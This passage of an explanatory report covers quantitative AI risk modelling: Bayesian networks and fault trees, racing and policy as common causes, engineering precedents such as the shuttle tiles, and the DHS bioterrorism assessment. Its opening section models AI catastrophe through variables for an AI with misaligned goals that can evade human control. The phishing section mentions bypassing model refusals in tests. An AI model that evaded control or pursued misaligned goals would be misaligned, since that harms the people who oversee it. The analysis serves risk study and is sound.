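| 6. The AI has misaligned goals | 2, 5 | With a design: 80% if users don't understand, 60% if they do |
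| 7. The AI can evade control | 2, 5 | Same as for misaligned goals |
| 8. The AI has enough power | 2, 4 | 100% if both hold |
| 9. People have an incentive to build and deploy it | 3, 6, 7, 8 | From 1% to 80% |
| 10. Someone builds it | 1, 2, 9 | If 1 and 2 hold: 95% with an incentive, 50% without |
| 11. Catastrophe | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | If 6, 7, 8 and 10 hold: 95% with an incentive, 10% without |

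The incentive depends mostly on whether people can see the dangers. The probability that it exists is 80 per cent if the dangers are hidden, however bad the AI is, but 1 per cent if people can see that the AI has misaligned goals and can evade control.

A reader can check the result by hand. The AI must be affordable, have a viable design and operate in surroundings that make catastrophe possible, which has probability 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.2. Given a design, misaligned goals and evasion occur together with probability 0.4 × 0.8² + 0.6 × 0.6², or 0.472. If all these conditions hold, the chance that someone builds the AI and a catastrophe follows is 73 per cent when the dangers are hidden and 6 per cent when they are visible, an average of 39.5 per cent. Therefore

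$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = 0.65 \times 0.65 \times 0.2 \times 0.472 \times 0.395 \approx 0.016$$

For every year, Pilditch's simulation drew the uncertain inputs 10,000 times from ranges around their central values and ran the network each time. The average chance of catastrophe was 1.7 per cent by 2070, with a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points, and 6.5 per cent by 2100. If someone has built AGI by 2070, the 2070 average rises to 5.3 per cent.

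The network's main advantage over simple multiplication is that it treats the viable design as a common cause of four later variables. These are misaligned goals, evasion, power and a finished AI, with overall probabilities of 44, 44, 13 and 32 per cent. Multiplying these gives 0.8 per cent for all four together, which is too low because it includes the uncertainty about the design four times. The network includes it once and gives 2.7 per cent.

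Some of the inputs are much weaker than the method. Carlsmith's first premise, also at 65 per cent, was that dangerous AI systems become both possible and affordable. This seems to cover Pilditch's first two variables, so treating them as independent may count the same doubt twice. With a single 65 per cent, the result would be 2.4 per cent instead of 1.6. The 20 per cent for dangerous surroundings matters even more, since the result is proportional to it. Pilditch combined several conflicting considerations into this figure and recommended more research on it. It largely explains why the total is lower than Carlsmith's 5 per cent, so the lower total is not simply a correction of Carlsmith's structure.

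Pilditch also assumed that the first two probabilities would rise in a straight line until 2070, which gives a 5.6 per cent chance that anyone builds AGI by 2043. As of the end of 2026, that looks far too low.

### Turning written arguments into networks

Building a large map by hand takes a great deal of expert time. Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, estimates that MTAIR's approach needs 200 to 400 hours per model, and that updating a model means rebuilding most of it. Meyer's master's thesis presents AMTAIR, a prototype that uses language models to do most of the work. It has five stages:

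1. The software converts a paper or blog post into plain text.
2. A language model extracts the argument. It first writes down the variables and arrows in a notation called ArgDown, and then adds probabilities in an extended version called BayesDown.
3. The software turns this text into a table of data and checks it, for instance for loops.
4. It builds the Bayesian network, with a conditional probability table for each variable.
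5. It draws an interactive diagram.

The second stage finds the structure and the probabilities in separate steps because errors in structure, such as a missing cause, differ from errors in numbers, such as a 0.7 that should have been 0.8. A person can correct the arrows before the language model extracts any probabilities. The software then generates a question for each probability it needs, and the language model searches the text for answers. It can convert "very likely" to about 0.85, for example.

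Meyer first tried this on three sentences about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass. One stated that people usually don't run the sprinkler when it rains. In the network, the probability that they do is 1 per cent, which is a strong reading of "usually". The network also puts the chance of rain at 20 per cent, a figure that isn't in the text. The overall probabilities in the results, 32 per cent for wet grass and 45 per cent for the sprinkler, appear to be mistaken, because the network's own tables imply roughly the reverse.

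Missing numbers are a more serious problem in long arguments, because authors seldom state every conditional probability. When one is missing, AMTAIR assumes as little as possible, which for a yes-or-no variable means 50 per cent. This overstates the probability of a rare event, though Meyer calls it conservative. In one sample of the notation, an existential catastrophe has a probability of 65 per cent if AI seeks power, 0.1 per cent if it doesn't, and 10 per cent overall. These figures imply a 15 per cent chance that AI seeks power. If the author had left out the 0.1 per cent and the software had filled in 50 per cent, the overall risk would have risen to 52 per cent.

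AMTAIR's main test case was Carlsmith's report, which it turned into a network of 23 variables and 29 arrows, with up to six levels between the first causes and the catastrophe. Carlsmith's six premises summarize a long report, so a network of this size can show dependencies that the premises leave out, but it is also an interpretation of the report. In Meyer's first attempts at extraction, about half the variables were subtly wrong, some arrows pointed backwards, and repeated runs produced different structures. Meyer then split the process into two steps and refined the prompts.

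The evidence on accuracy is thin. Meyer calls the validation preliminary and reports strong agreement with experts on the main causal structure but more variation in the probabilities. The thesis mentions 80 per cent of the structure only as a hypothetical level at which the tool would still be useful. Much of the discussion of robustness describes tests that still need to be run. The language models of 2026 are much stronger than the ones Meyer used and probably make fewer mistakes, but they can't recover a probability that the author of the source text never had.

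Meyer expects a typical document to take two to five minutes. Even with several days of careful checking, AMTAIR would save time compared with hundreds of hours. An analyst could also run it several times on the same text and look for arrows that appear in only some of the results, since these often mark places where the text is ambiguous.

### A narrower network for phishing

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, starts with the much smaller question of how likely an employee is to open a phishing email. Phishing uses deceptive messages to obtain passwords, money or access to a computer. In the sample network, that likelihood depends on variables for the attack, such as how well an AI writes, and for the defence, such as email filtering.

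The white paper matches each part of the problem with evidence that could inform it. Tests of AI models and attempts to bypass their refusals can help estimate how realistic the messages are. Threat reports can help with targeting, and prices on criminal markets can help with automation. Historical counts show the volume of attacks, which rose from about 275,000 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. That rise doesn't measure the effect of AI, because criminals had other reasons to send more messages.

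Its makers present the network as an illustration and did not fill it with estimates from this evidence. They conclude that there is still no standard way to turn the results of AI evaluations into probabilities. A study they cite suggests why this is hard. Messages from a fully automated AI system got 54 per cent of recipients to click, compared with 12 per cent for traditional phishing, but an AI model also detected 97.25 per cent of phishing messages without any false alarms.

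If everyone used the detector, and people were as likely to click on the messages it missed as on any others, the click rate would be 0.54 times the 2.75 per cent of messages missed, or 1.5 per cent. But the messages that fool a detector may also be the ones most likely to fool people. And if only half of the targets use the detector, the average click rate is about 28 per cent. The number of organisations with a good filter would then matter far more than another decimal place in the evaluation of the AI.

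The network is meant to give risk thresholds a clearer meaning. Many AI companies promise extra safeguards if a model gives attackers "meaningful" or "significant" help, without saying how much help that is. With a completed network, a developer could calculate the probability that the risk is low, medium, high or intolerable, and update it after a new evaluation or attack. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as intolerable and what the developer must do then. The white paper treats what counts as intolerable as a question for society rather than for statisticians.

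### Why the tables grow so quickly

A yes-or-no variable with *n* yes-or-no parents needs one probability for every combination of the parents' states:

$$\text{entries} = 2^n$$

The conditional probability table for a binary variable needs 8 entries if the variable has three binary parents, 32 if it has five, and 1,024 if it has ten. An expert who spent one minute on each entry would need 17 hours for the ten-parent variable, and adding one more parent would double the work. If the variable and its ten parents each had three states, the expert would have to estimate two numbers for each of 59,049 combinations of parent states. This makes it harder to replace the simple success-or-failure steps in many cyber models with degrees of success.

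The number of probabilities needed therefore depends more on how many arrows point to each variable than on the size of the network. A chain of 1,000 yes-or-no variables, each with one parent except the first, needs 1,999 probabilities, while a single yes-or-no variable with 11 such parents needs 2,048. Racing, policy and security add to the problem because each can affect many variables, and every new arrow doubles the probability table of the variable it points to.

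Incident data alone can't fill in a large conditional probability table. If a node has ten yes-or-no parents and there are records of 100 incidents, at least 924 of the 1,024 combinations of parent states would have no incident. Someone has to guess the entries for those combinations or find a rule that fills them in.

Pilditch's network stays manageable because 43 of the 73 entries in its probability tables are zero. The catastrophe variable has five parents and 32 entries, but 30 of them are zero because a catastrophe requires four of the parents. These zeros are justified only if the outcomes they rule out are impossible. For instance, the network rules out a catastrophe from an AI that people can control, so it excludes deliberate misuse.

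Another solution is to put summary variables between the conditions and the outcome. Suppose ten conditions affect the chance of an unsafe release, five through the quality of testing and five through the pressure to launch. The tables for testing and pressure then need 32 entries each, and the table for the release needs 4, so the total falls from 1,024 to 68. This is valid only if the ten conditions have no other effect on the release. Analysts can also use formulas such as noisy-OR, which calculate a whole table from a few numbers.

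Large networks are slow to calculate as well as hard to fill in. Meyer expects exact calculation to remain practical up to about 30 or 40 variables with a moderate number of arrows. Beyond that, analysts usually have to use random sampling, which gives approximate answers.

### What large and small networks have delivered

MTAIR's most useful product so far is its map. Someone who doubts that takeoff will be fast can follow the arrows and see which other conclusions should change. The map also includes routes to catastrophe that smaller models leave out. But a map this large is hard to check, and its calculations depend on expert estimates that the team had not yet collected.

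Small networks are easier to criticize: a critic can recompute Pilditch's result in a few lines and object to a particular entry. The phishing network has produced a list of things to measure, but no estimate of the risk. The Berkeley researchers expect near-term work to focus on small and medium-sized networks for narrow questions, which seems sensible while data are scarce.

A small network can lose important conditions by folding them into a single number. MTAIR has a module for a race to build HLMI. Pilditch mentions competition mainly as one reason why somebody might build a dangerous AI without a clear incentive, and sets the chance of this at 50 per cent. If racing raised that figure to 80 per cent, the risk would go up by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so racing would look almost harmless. But racing could also lead developers to ignore dangers they can see. If the incentive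 to build a visibly misaligned and uncontrollable AI rose from 1 to 50 per cent, the risk would increase from 1.6 to 2.4 per cent. An analyst could use the large map to find such conditions and then give them their own variables in a small network.

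## Encoding racing, policy and security as background conditions

Racing seemed to add almost no risk in Pilditch's network because it was included only as one reason for a single number. An analyst who makes racing a separate variable must decide how to connect it to the failures. There are at least five ways to do this, and some of them give very different answers from the same facts.

Suppose a company has three safeguards against dangerous flaws in its AI systems: tests before release, a review by people outside the project, and monitoring after release. The top event, serious harm, occurs if a system has a dangerous flaw and all three safeguards fail. Racing is intense with probability 0.2. Given the state of racing, the safeguards fail independently, each with probability 0.5 if racing is intense and 0.05 otherwise.

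| Racing | Probability | One given safeguard fails | All three fail | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intense | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.0250 |
| Not intense | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.000125 | 0.0001 |
| Overall | 1 | 0.14 | 0.0251 | 0.0251 |

An analyst who knew only that each safeguard fails 14 per cent of the time, and assumed the failures were independent, would calculate the probability of all three failing as 0.14³, or 0.0027. The true probability is 0.025, about nine times higher. If 30 per cent of systems have a dangerous flaw, the top event has a probability of 0.0075, or about one system in 130. Assuming independence would give about one in 1,200.

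### Events, switches and conditions in a fault tree

The simplest option is to add "intense racing" to the fault tree as a basic event with probability 0.2. If the analyst puts it under an OR gate below each safeguard's failure, racing alone defeats all three safeguards in the tree, and the top event's probability rises to 0.06, eight times too high. A basic event works better for something people do because of racing, such as cancelling the outside review to meet a launch date. The cancellation defeats that safeguard by itself, and a company can count how often it has happened.

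The analyst must then exclude cancelled reviews from the ordinary review failures. The National Academies' *Overall Framework of Probabilistic Risk Analysis* criticises a study of shipping in Prince William Sound, Alaska, for a similar mistake. The study assumed that human error caused 80 per cent of the risk and technical failure 20 per cent. A faulty repair could count once as a human error and again as the engine failure it led to. The split also depends on how far back the analyst looks, because they can trace almost any failure to a human decision. A claim that racing causes a fixed share of AI risk would have the same problems.

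A house event is a switch that the analyst sets before running the calculation, giving the event a probability of 1 when on and 0 when off. According to PTC's software documentation page *House Event*, analysts often use house events to enable or disable whole branches of a tree. In the example, each safeguard could have one branch for intense racing and another for its absence. The top event then has probability 0.0375 with racing switched on and about 0.00004 with it off, a thousandfold difference.

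An analyst can calculate those two figures without estimating how likely racing is. This makes a house event useful for policy, since a ministry can compare two drafts of a law without forecasting the vote. But neither figure is the overall risk, which still requires the weights 0.2 and 0.8. The number of runs also doubles with every switch, so racing, policy and security need eight runs, and ten conditions would need 1,024.

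An analyst can also attach a condition with an INHIBIT gate, which often suits security. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an employee tries to copy the model's weights this year, and a 30 per cent chance that the company's network would let such large files out. If the attempt succeeds only when the network lets the files out, the chance of theft is 3 per cent.

For racing, such a condition would mean that the three failures lead to harm only when racing is intense. In the example, this lowers the result only from 0.00753 to 0.00750, because the three safeguards almost never fail together without intense racing. But if each safeguard failed with probability 0.3 without intense racing, the condition would leave out almost half of the risk.

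Ordinary gates are also poorly suited to cases where one failure makes another more likely. For example, poor testing may leave the monitoring team with more problems than it can handle. ReliaSoft's *Fault Tree Analysis*, another page of software documentation, lists this kind of dependency, called load sharing, as something classic fault trees don't use.

### One parent for several failures

In a Bayesian network, racing can be a parent of all three safeguards. This encoding gives the correct 0.0251. It needs seven numbers for racing and the safeguards: one for the chance of intense racing and two for each safeguard.

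The network also shows why the failures occur together. Intense racing makes every safeguard more likely to fail, so one failure is evidence of racing and raises the probability of the others, even though no safeguard affects any other in this model. If the tests fail, the probability of intense racing rises from 20 to 71 per cent, so the probability that the outside review fails rises from 14 to 37 per cent. If the review fails too, the probability that monitoring fails rises to 48 per cent. Multiplying 0.14, 0.37 and 0.48 again gives 0.025 as the probability that all three fail.

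A shared parent is the natural choice for representing any condition that weakens several safeguards. The modeler must then assign the condition a probability, but treating racing as a matter of chance ignores that companies choose whether to race.

### Modifying the probabilities

An analyst may find it easier to ask an expert how much racing raises the chance of failure than to ask for every entry in a probability table. In the example, intense racing multiplies the chance of failure by ten, from 0.05 to 0.5. A multiplier like this is easy to apply to other safeguards, but it can produce impossible probabilities. For example, a safeguard that normally fails with probability 0.2 would fail with probability 2. Multiplying the odds avoids this problem. Racing raises the odds of failure from 1:19 to 1:1, a factor of 19, and the same factor raises a probability of 0.2 to about 0.83.

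Averaging the multiplier over the two states of racing is a worse mistake because the result looks reasonable. The average is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8, which gives each safeguard its correct overall failure rate of 0.14. But multiplying those three rates gives 0.0027 again, which leaves out racing's main effect even though each rate accounts for racing. To keep that effect, the multiplier must apply to all three safeguards together, which in practice means making racing their shared parent.

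If several conditions weaken the same safeguard, the noisy-OR formula can fill in the table. Each condition that is present has its own independent chance of making the safeguard fail. A "leak" probability covers all the causes that the analyst has not listed:

$$P(\text{failure}) = 1 - (1 - \text{leak}) \times \prod_{i \text{ present}} (1 - p_i)$$

For monitoring, let the leak be 0.05, and let the separate chances be 0.474 for intense racing, 0.2 for weak law and 0.1 for poor security. The figure for racing is slightly below 0.5 because the leak already accounts for some of the failures that occur under intense racing. The formula gives these results:

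| Conditions present | Chance that monitoring fails |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| Poor security | 0.15 |
| Weak law | 0.24 |
| Intense racing | 0.50 |
| Intense racing and weak law | 0.60 |
| All three | 0.64 |

Four estimates replace a table of eight entries here. With ten conditions, 11 estimates would replace 1,024.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, SaferAI uses the same kind of formula for attackers who can reach a goal by several routes. It sets the leak to zero for simplicity, but acknowledges that its models may not include every route. In the three-safeguard example, removing the leak would lower the probability of the top event from 0.0075 to 0.0064. It would also imply that harm is impossible without intense racing, a much stronger claim than most analysts would want to make.

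Noisy-OR works badly when one condition determines whether another matters. Suppose a strict law keeps tests long even in a race. The tests then fail with probability 0.1 under intense racing with a strict law, 0.1 under a weak law without intense racing, and 0.6 when racing is intense and the law is weak. Noisy-OR, using the first two figures and a leak of 0.05, gives only 0.15 for the combination. Racing and policy could easily interact this way, since a law on testing is largely meant to stop companies from cutting tests under pressure. The full table has only four entries in this case, so the analyst should fill it in.

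### Making "intense racing" something two people can score

The probabilities mean little if one analyst calls a company's situation intense racing and another calls it normal competition. The National Academies' example of a ship that runs aground includes the skill of the crew, which the analyst has to measure on a specified scale, estimating how common each level is among the ships that visit the area. Racing likewise needs a specified scale and an estimate of how common each level is among a defined group of companies.

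For instance, an analyst could score each company once a quarter, and call racing intense if at least two of these statements are true:

- In the past three months, a rival has released a system that matches or beats the company's best one on an agreed set of tests.
- In the past six months, the company has brought forward a launch after a rival's announcement.
- A contract or investment worth more than a tenth of the company's yearly revenue depends on a launch by a fixed date.

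The thresholds are arbitrary, but two people using the same documents should usually reach the same answer. The list leaves out shortened tests because counting them as evidence of racing would make the arrow from racing to testing true partly by definition.

To check the definition, two people can score the same cases separately. Suppose they score 50 company-quarters and agree on 44, and each calls 11 of them intense. Agreement of 88 per cent sounds excellent, but two people who assigned the same number of "intense" labels at random would agree about 66 per cent of the time. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the largest possible improvement on chance:

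$$\kappa = \frac{0.88 - 0.66}{1 - 0.66} \approx 0.65$$

That is decent agreement, though the two scorers should still discuss the six cases where they differed and tighten the wording.

A definition of intense racing can also be too broad. Suppose an analyst loosens it so that 40 per cent of cases count as intense, and in the newly included half the safeguards still fail only 5 per cent of the time. The average failure rate in the broad category is 27.5 per cent. If the analyst treats the safeguards as independent within that category, the overall chance that all three fail is calculated as 0.0084, a third of the true figure. The broad category mixes companies under real pressure with companies that are not, so it no longer accounts for all the dependence between failures.

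Policy and security are somewhat easier to score. A law can count as strict if, on a given date, it sets a minimum testing time and lets a regulator halt a release. For security, the analyst could use the five classes of attacker, from hobbyist hackers to the most capable states, that SaferAI borrows from the research organisation RAND. A company's score would be the strongest class that outside testers think it could keep out.

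Jackson and colleagues suggest that models could share parts, including recurring risk factors. A common scale for racing would be a good candidate, because its effects in two models are hard to compare if the models define it differently. Cybersecurity already has a widely used catalogue of attackers' steps, but there is no equivalent for loss of control.

### How engineers included management in their models

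Engineers faced a similar problem with managers who cut maintenance budgets or rewarded speed. *Human and management factors in probabilistic risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell and Murphy, 1996) describes the System-Action-Management (SAM) approach. The analyst begins with a risk model of the physical system, adds the decisions and actions that change its probabilities, and then adds the management factors that influence those actions.

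In the ship example, the physical model runs from a loss of propulsion to drifting, grounding and an oil spill. Poor maintenance makes the engine more likely to fail, and a skilled crew is better at controlling the drift. Budgets and deadlines affect maintenance, while personnel policy affects the crew's skill. Management never appears as a cause of the spill alongside the engine failure. It changes the probabilities through what people do:

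$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{management}) = \sum_{\text{actions}} P(\text{failure} \mid \text{action}) \times P(\text{action} \mid \text{management})$$

The same approach can explain the figures in the three-safeguard example. Suppose managers cut corners on a safeguard with probability 0.8 under intense racing and 0.05 otherwise, and the safeguard fails with probability 0.62 if they cut corners and 0.02 if they don't. These figures give the original failure probabilities of 0.5 under intense racing and 0.05 otherwise. They are easier to investigate because a company's records may show how often it shortened a test, while few records would show directly how racing affects safety.

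The extra layer also shows that the result of 0.0251 holds only if managers decide about each safeguard separately. If one executive instead decides to cut corners on all three or none, with the same probabilities, the chance that all three fail is 0.048, almost twice as high. Racing then no longer fully explains the dependence between the failures, so the executive's decision needs its own variable.

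*The SAM Framework* (Murphy and Paté-Cornell, 1996) offers several models of how management affects what people intend to do, and a separate model of whether they carry it out. In the models of intention, people may weigh all the consequences, reason within the limits of their time and knowledge, or follow a rule. The differences matter for policy because a fine for short tests may change the mind of a manager who weighs consequences but do little about one who follows the company's usual schedule. The paper illustrates the models with a hypothetical case of transporting hazardous materials, which doesn't show how well they predict real behaviour.

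### The tiles of the space shuttle

Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck carried out one of the best-known studies of this kind on the tiles that protected NASA's space shuttle from heat during re-entry. *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle* explains that they divided the shuttle's surface into zones and estimated four probabilities for each: that a tile comes off because of debris or a poor bond, that its neighbours follow, that heat burns through the skin beneath, and that a critical system fails as a result. The second probability reflects load sharing, since the gap left by a lost tile disturbs the air, which can pull off the next tile.

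In their 1990 report to NASA, they estimated the chance of losing the shuttle because of the tiles at about 1 in 1,000 per flight, roughly a tenth of the total risk. About 15 per cent of the tiles accounted for 85 per cent of the tile risk, so a tile in that group was on average about 32 times as dangerous as one outside it. Some of the most critical tiles were not in the hottest areas, so a temperature map alone would have been a poor guide to inspection.

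Management affected the model mainly through the quality of the tiles' bond. Paté-Cornell (2004), in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, recalls that tile technicians earned less than other technicians, so experienced ones tended to leave. They were also under heavy pressure to finish before the next flight. At least one spat into the glue to make it set faster, which could weaken the bond later. Schedule pressure could thus create a defect that the standard pull test might miss. Similarly, racing might lead an AI developer to train a model carelessly and then rely on a test that can't find the flaw.

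Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck calculated that better maintenance could cut the tile risk by about 70 per cent. NASA raised the technicians' pay and used the map of critical tiles to plan inspections, but the centre that set the maintenance procedures decided the study didn't justify changing them. A contractor later reduced the risk estimate to 1 in 3,000 by counting tiles lost in flight instead of weakly bonded tiles. Only one tile had been lost in 68 flights. Two more then came off, and the estimate returned to about 1 in 1,000. Paté-Cornell thinks weak bonds were the better measure because they were common enough to count before anything went wrong. An analyst of AI risk might similarly learn more from counting shortened tests than from the small number of disasters.

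In 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return after debris struck its left wing at launch. The 1990 report had warned about debris from the external fuel tank's insulation. It had not examined the reinforced panels on the edge of the wing, which the debris seems to have hit first, so it warned about the right kind of danger without predicting that accident.

Different NASA centres managed the tank and the tiles. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) argue in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* that analysts must look at the whole system from the top down to notice a dependency like this. NASA's risk software at the time combined estimates for separate subsystems from the bottom up and did not treat common causes properly. AI developers could make the same mistake if their testing, security and monitoring teams each estimated their own failure rate and somebody multiplied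 the results.

The shuttle study is good evidence that a risk model can show where management matters, but weaker evidence that anyone can measure the effect precisely. Paté-Cornell and Murphy write that in their studies of the shuttle's tiles, an oil platform and anaesthesia, they could only roughly estimate the links between management and failure, most often from expert opinion. AI analysts will probably have to do the same, with less experience to draw on.

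### Common causes without names

Sometimes engineers know that similar components fail together but can't list all the reasons. They may then use a beta factor, written β, which is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause that disables all the similar components at once. If each of three components fails with probability *q*, then approximately

$$P(\text{all three fail}) = \beta q + \left[(1 - \beta)q\right]^3$$

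With *q* = 0.14 and β = 0.1, the result is 0.016, six times the figure for independent failures. A β of about 0.17 gives the correct value of 0.025.

The method needs only one extra number, which engineers can estimate from failure records for pumps or valves. But it assumes that the shared cause always disables everything, whereas under intense racing each safeguard still has an even chance of working. If the company adds a fourth safeguard of the same kind, the beta factor that fits three safeguards gives a 0.024 chance that all four fail, which is hardly any improvement, while the network with racing gives 0.0125. A beta factor also doesn't help the company decide what to do about the shared cause, because it doesn't identify the cause. It is most useful as a quick check on whether an assumption of independence could be badly wrong.

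Analysts can combine trees and networks, as SaferAI's method does by placing pieces of fault and event trees inside a Bayesian network. The trees show which steps an attack needs, and the network represents causes that the steps share, such as the attacker's skill. If two routes to the same goal have a step in common, the method calculates that step once instead of treating the routes as independent.

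In the three-safeguard example, the hybrid keeps an AND gate for the flaw and the three failures, and adds racing as a parent of the failures. The AND rule determines all 16 entries in the gate's table, so the analyst estimates only eight numbers, the seven for racing and the safeguards plus the chance of a flaw. For most models of AI risk, the hybrid is probably the best arrangement because it adds background conditions without making the sequence of failures harder to read.

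### The case for few parameters

Jackson and colleagues count 10 pairs among five parameters and 45 among ten, following the formula *n*(*n* − 1)/2. They say that the usual assumption that parameters are independent is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Touzet and colleagues likewise find that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook such dependencies. Jackson and colleagues see the difficulty of modeling dependencies well as a strong reason to use few parameters, because each dependency may add new numbers so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of modeling it.

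The three-safeguard example gives this objection some support. If nobody knows whether safeguards fail with probability 0.3 or 0.7 under intense racing, the probability of the top event could be anywhere from 0.0017 to 0.021. This twelvefold range is wider than the ninefold error from assuming independence, so a sceptic could say that the analyst has replaced a wrong estimate with an imprecise one.

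Assuming independence doesn't remove that uncertainty. It gives between 0.0003 and 0.0017 for the same two cases, which is too low by a factor of five to twelve.

Naming the shared cause is better than estimating a correlation for every pair of failures. In the example, the correlation between any two failures is 0.27. Analysts can build such correlations into a model with a copula, a function that links variables without changing their individual probabilities. But correlations between pairs don't determine how often all three safeguards fail together. With the same averages and the same correlations, that probability could be anything from zero to 5.2 per cent, depending on which copula the analyst picks. For ten safeguards, one shared parent with two states needs 21 numbers, compared with 45 pairwise correlations, and those 21 determine the probability of every combination of failures.

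The case for using few parameters is therefore mostly a reason to leave out conditions that make little difference. If poor lighting in the test laboratory affects only the tests and is unrelated to racing or the other safeguards, the analyst can average it into the tests' failure rate without changing the probability of the top event. But racing affects all three safeguards, and averaging it in the same way would lower the estimated risk by almost nine tenths.

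## Developers and states as chance nodes

In the three-safeguard example, intense racing had a fixed probability of 0.2. But companies and governments choose whether to race, and they may choose differently if the rules change. An analyst who models an actor's conduct as a chance node assumes that the policy under study affects that conduct only through the arrows already drawn.

Suppose developers A and B each cut corners on safety with probability 0.3, independently of each other. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. A new rule then lowers A's probability to 0.1 but doesn't apply to B, perhaps because B is in another country. The result depends on how B reacts:

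| Situation | A cuts corners | B cuts corners | At least one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.51 |
| Rule, and B carries on as before | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.37 |
| Rule, and B exploits the opening | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Rule, and B had raced only because A did | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.19 |

If B is a chance node with a fixed probability of 0.3, the model gives 0.37 and the rule looks helpful. But the rule backfires if B's probability rises above about 0.46.

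The analyst can include B's reaction by drawing an arrow from the rule to B and entering a probability of 0.3 without the rule and 0.6 with it. The network is then correct, but only because somebody foresaw the reaction, and the analyst needs a separate estimate for every other rule under consideration. B's past conduct is a poor guide because it predates the rule. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that relationships measured under one policy may not hold under another because people change their plans.

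The table also assumes that B reacts to the rule without seeing what A does. If B copied A, the chance that at least one of them cuts corners would be 0.3 without the rule and 0.1 with it.

### The dispute over bioterrorism

American officials faced the same difficulty with terrorists. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk from 28 biological agents, such as anthrax, to help the government plan its defences. It based the method on risk studies of nuclear reactors. *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006* describes an event tree with 17 stages and about a billion possible paths. Twelve stages represented terrorists' choices, including the target, the agent and how to spread it. The other five were chances to detect or stop the attack. Experts supplied probabilities for all 17 stages, including the terrorists'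 choices, as they might for a pump failure.

That description comes from a 2008 review by a committee of the US National Research Council. The committee objected that the probability of an adversary's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". If scientists discovered that an agent was far deadlier than they had thought, the assessment would give terrorists the same chance of choosing it. The probabilities would also stay the same if the government built a defence that terrorists could see.

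In a hypothetical case, analysts give terrorists a 70 per cent chance of attacking a station, where 100 people would die, and a 30 per cent chance of attacking a stadium, where 60 would. An attack would therefore kill 88 people on average. A new defence would cut deaths at the station to 20. If the probabilities stay fixed, the average falls to 32. If the terrorists notice the defence and switch to the stadium, it falls only to 60.

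The committee found other faults. The department had scaled its results so that the risks of all the agents added up to 1, so a detection system that cut the deaths from every agent by two thirds would not have changed any scaled figure. A formula for repeated attacks gave an average of 1.25 attacks in a case where the right answer was 10. The committee unanimously advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected it.

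The Department of Homeland Security had already responded to a draft of the review in its *DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008). It said that intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' aims and reasoning before giving their probabilities. Stephen Pollock, a committee member, had said at a 2007 meeting that this was entirely possible. The department admitted only one mathematical mistake, which it said hadn't affected the results.

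It also criticised the models that the committee preferred, which assumed that terrorists know which attack would do the most damage. Even after a decade of work, the US government could not always predict this. Terrorists choose targets based on the damage they expect. In the invented case, terrorists who wrongly believe that an attack on the stadium would kill only 10 people will still attack the station, and 20 people will die. The fixed probabilities give neither this figure nor the 60.

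In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) took the defence of this method further. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, and that a terrorist's choice is no different in this respect from a natural hazard or an engineering failure. They also thought no single method was likely to be enough for terrorism. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) replied that probabilistic risk assessment is "unjustified in general" for terrorism, because terrorists can seek information and study their options before they choose. They recommended looking for defences that work acceptably even if attackers know more than defenders do.

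Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Bennett had managed the assessment, and Brown had sat on the committee. According to the department, the committee's chair, Gregory Parnell, had also spent a year presenting one of the recommended alternatives at conferences.

Ezell and colleagues seem to be right about forecasts, since an expert who knows a terrorist group well can reasonably estimate what it will do under present defences. But the department wanted to guide spending on new defences, and the committee's objection holds for that purpose. The experts would have to re-estimate the terrorists' choices for each defence being considered, and the committee found no sign that the experts had analysed those decisions in that much depth.

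### Calculating what the actors will do

*Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, another chapter of the review, compares three replacements. The simplest turns the terrorists' chance nodes into decision nodes, and a computer then picks the branch with the greatest expected damage. It is fairly cheap because it reuses most of the existing tree. In another, the defender invests in defences *d*, the attacker sees them and chooses an attack *a*, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever measures *m* the investments have made possible:

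$$\min_{d} \; \max_{a} \; \min_{m} \; \text{damage}(d, a, m)$$

The committee calls this model very conservative because the defender prepares for the worst attack. The last option is a game that also allows for uncertainty about the damage, but nobody yet knew how long it would take to compute for problems of realistic size.

The committee assumed that terrorists want roughly what the defender wants to avoid. This assumption doesn't fit AI developers. A rival company wants to be first and may accept some risk of catastrophe to get there, but it doesn't want a catastrophe. An analyst who treated it as an enemy trying to do the most damage would exaggerate the danger and overlook agreements that would benefit both companies.

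Koller and Milch's *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (2003) offers a more suitable diagram. Each actor has its own decision nodes and utility nodes, which record how much it values each outcome. Arrows into a decision show what the actor knows when it chooses. The analyst looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no actor could do better by changing only its own. The diagram also shows which decisions the analyst can solve separately. If B sees A's move before acting, the analyst can work out B's best reply to each possible move and then A's best move, but if neither sees the other's choice, the analyst has to solve both decisions together.

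*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) adds Pearl's distinction between seeing and doing. It separates changes that actors can take into account when choosing their strategies from changes that come too late to affect that choice. In the example with A and B, 0.37 is the right answer if B never hears of the rule or can't alter its plans in time. If B can adapt, the answer may be 0.64, 0.19 or something else.

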